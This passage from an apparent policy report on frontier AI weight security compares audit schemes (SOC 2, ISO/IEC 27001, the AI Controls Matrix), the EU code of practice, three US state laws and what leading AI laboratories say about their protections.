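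Third-party certification would add little while the draft leaves so many values blank. An inspector who finds a limit of ten megabits per second can report only that the company chose ten and that the hardware enforces it. For results to mean roughly the same thing at every site, the task force would first have to set minimum requirements for the bandwidth limit, the accelerator sample and the frequency of theft tests.

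A certification body also wouldn't need to do all the work itself. FIPS 140-3 laboratories already test encryptors, and a Common Criteria laboratory could examine an accelerator model once for all its buyers. The outside inspectors could concentrate on the site, for example by trying to send a large test file out of an enclave through every available route.

### What auditors examine under SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI Controls Matrix

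Most AI companies already pay for a different type of outside audit. In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the *AI Controls Matrix*, a list of 243 control objectives for AI systems. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 are older and apply to companies of every kind. Auditors examine different evidence under each of the three schemes.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | AI Controls Matrix |
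|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An accounting firm | A certification body | At the first level, only the company itself |
| Main subject | Whether the company's stated controls meet general criteria | Whether the company manages its security risks systematically | The company's answers on AI-specific controls, including model security |
| Typical evidence | A sample of staff departures, to see whether the company removed each person's access | Risk assessments, internal audits and records of corrected problems | A completed questionnaire |
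| Period | A single date for Type 1, usually several months for Type 2 | Three years, with yearly checks | The date of the answers |

A SOC 2 Type 2 report can be useful to an owner of weights. If the audited company claims that two people approve every export, the auditor can pick a sample of exports and look for both approvals. The report also lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, so a customer learns more from it than from a one-page certificate. But the company describes its own controls, so if it has no control on exports, the auditor might have nothing to sample.

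An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor focuses more on how the company makes decisions. The company identifies its risks, chooses controls and explains why it left out any of the controls listed in the standard. It could assess the risk of a foreign state stealing its model weights, accept that risk and still pass if it followed its own process.

The AI Controls Matrix deals more directly with models than the other two, but a self-assessment relies only on the company's own statements. The Alliance's higher level adds an outside certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. That certificate, too, covers a management system and doesn't involve trying to break the software.

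All three let the company define what it submits. A SOC 2 report on a chat service may exclude the cluster where the company trains its next model. If the company rents its servers, the report may also exclude the cloud provider's buildings and hypervisors and refer readers to the provider's own report. A buyer has to read the scope as carefully as the boundary in a Common Criteria security target.

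### What the EU code of practice requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance by other means, and the Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. Under the chapter's sixth commitment, a company that signs has to protect its models and their physical infrastructure adequately, and set a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state.

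An appendix to the chapter calls for a register of every place where the company stores weights, encryption during storage and transport, and decryption only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It also calls for restricted physical access and, where appropriate, confidential computing with attestation. A company that departs from these measures must achieve the same objectives another way.

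The code is looser on audits. It calls for regular outside security reviews if the company's own expertise isn't sufficient, but it doesn't require a Common Criteria, EUCC or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Under the Commission's text, companies may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the chapter's provisions, so a certificate could serve as evidence. A hypervisor certificate would support only a small part of the sixth commitment.

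### What the three American state laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it, the framework must cover cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but the law doesn't require a yearly outside audit.

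Developers must also describe how they take account of national and international standards, according to the summary of SB 53 on CalMatters. The bill doesn't specify a certificate or security level, so a developer could cite SP 800-53, the SL5 draft or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Developers must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

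This approach follows from the legislature's stated intent to create more transparency, in the text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). But transparency about weight security is limited. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers may redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity and trade secrets. This is reasonable, since a published bandwidth limit would help a thief plan, but it also means that the public may not be able to tell a strong programme from a weak one.

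New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also imposes duties to disclose. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to outside certification, but the auditor examines the developer, not a product. Such an audit would be most useful for protecting weights if the developer had made specific, testable promises, such as a limit on outgoing data.

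A developer can use one framework document to address several of these laws. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template that marks which parts come from the EU code and which from SB 53. METR interprets the code as requiring the framework to describe how the developer complies with the code's commitments on mitigations, which include security.

### What leading laboratories say they meet

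In the security information they published for customers in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, which come from organisational audits. These audits mainly reassure businesses that send the companies their data. They don't establish how well either company protects its model weights against state attackers.

Anthropic has been more specific about weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes protections aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights and allowing only approved programs to run on staff computers. They also include preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth, based on the same reasoning as the SL5 draft. Anthropic did not publish the bandwidth limits, so outsiders can't repeat the 93-day calculation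 for its models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale to recommend security in line with SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues call for SL5 for the same kind of automated research. Google's levels are recommendations for future models, so they don't show how secure its data centres are now.

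Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft, although contributors don't necessarily endorse it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practices of frontier AI organisations do not reach SL5, and that without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they can protect it at that level.
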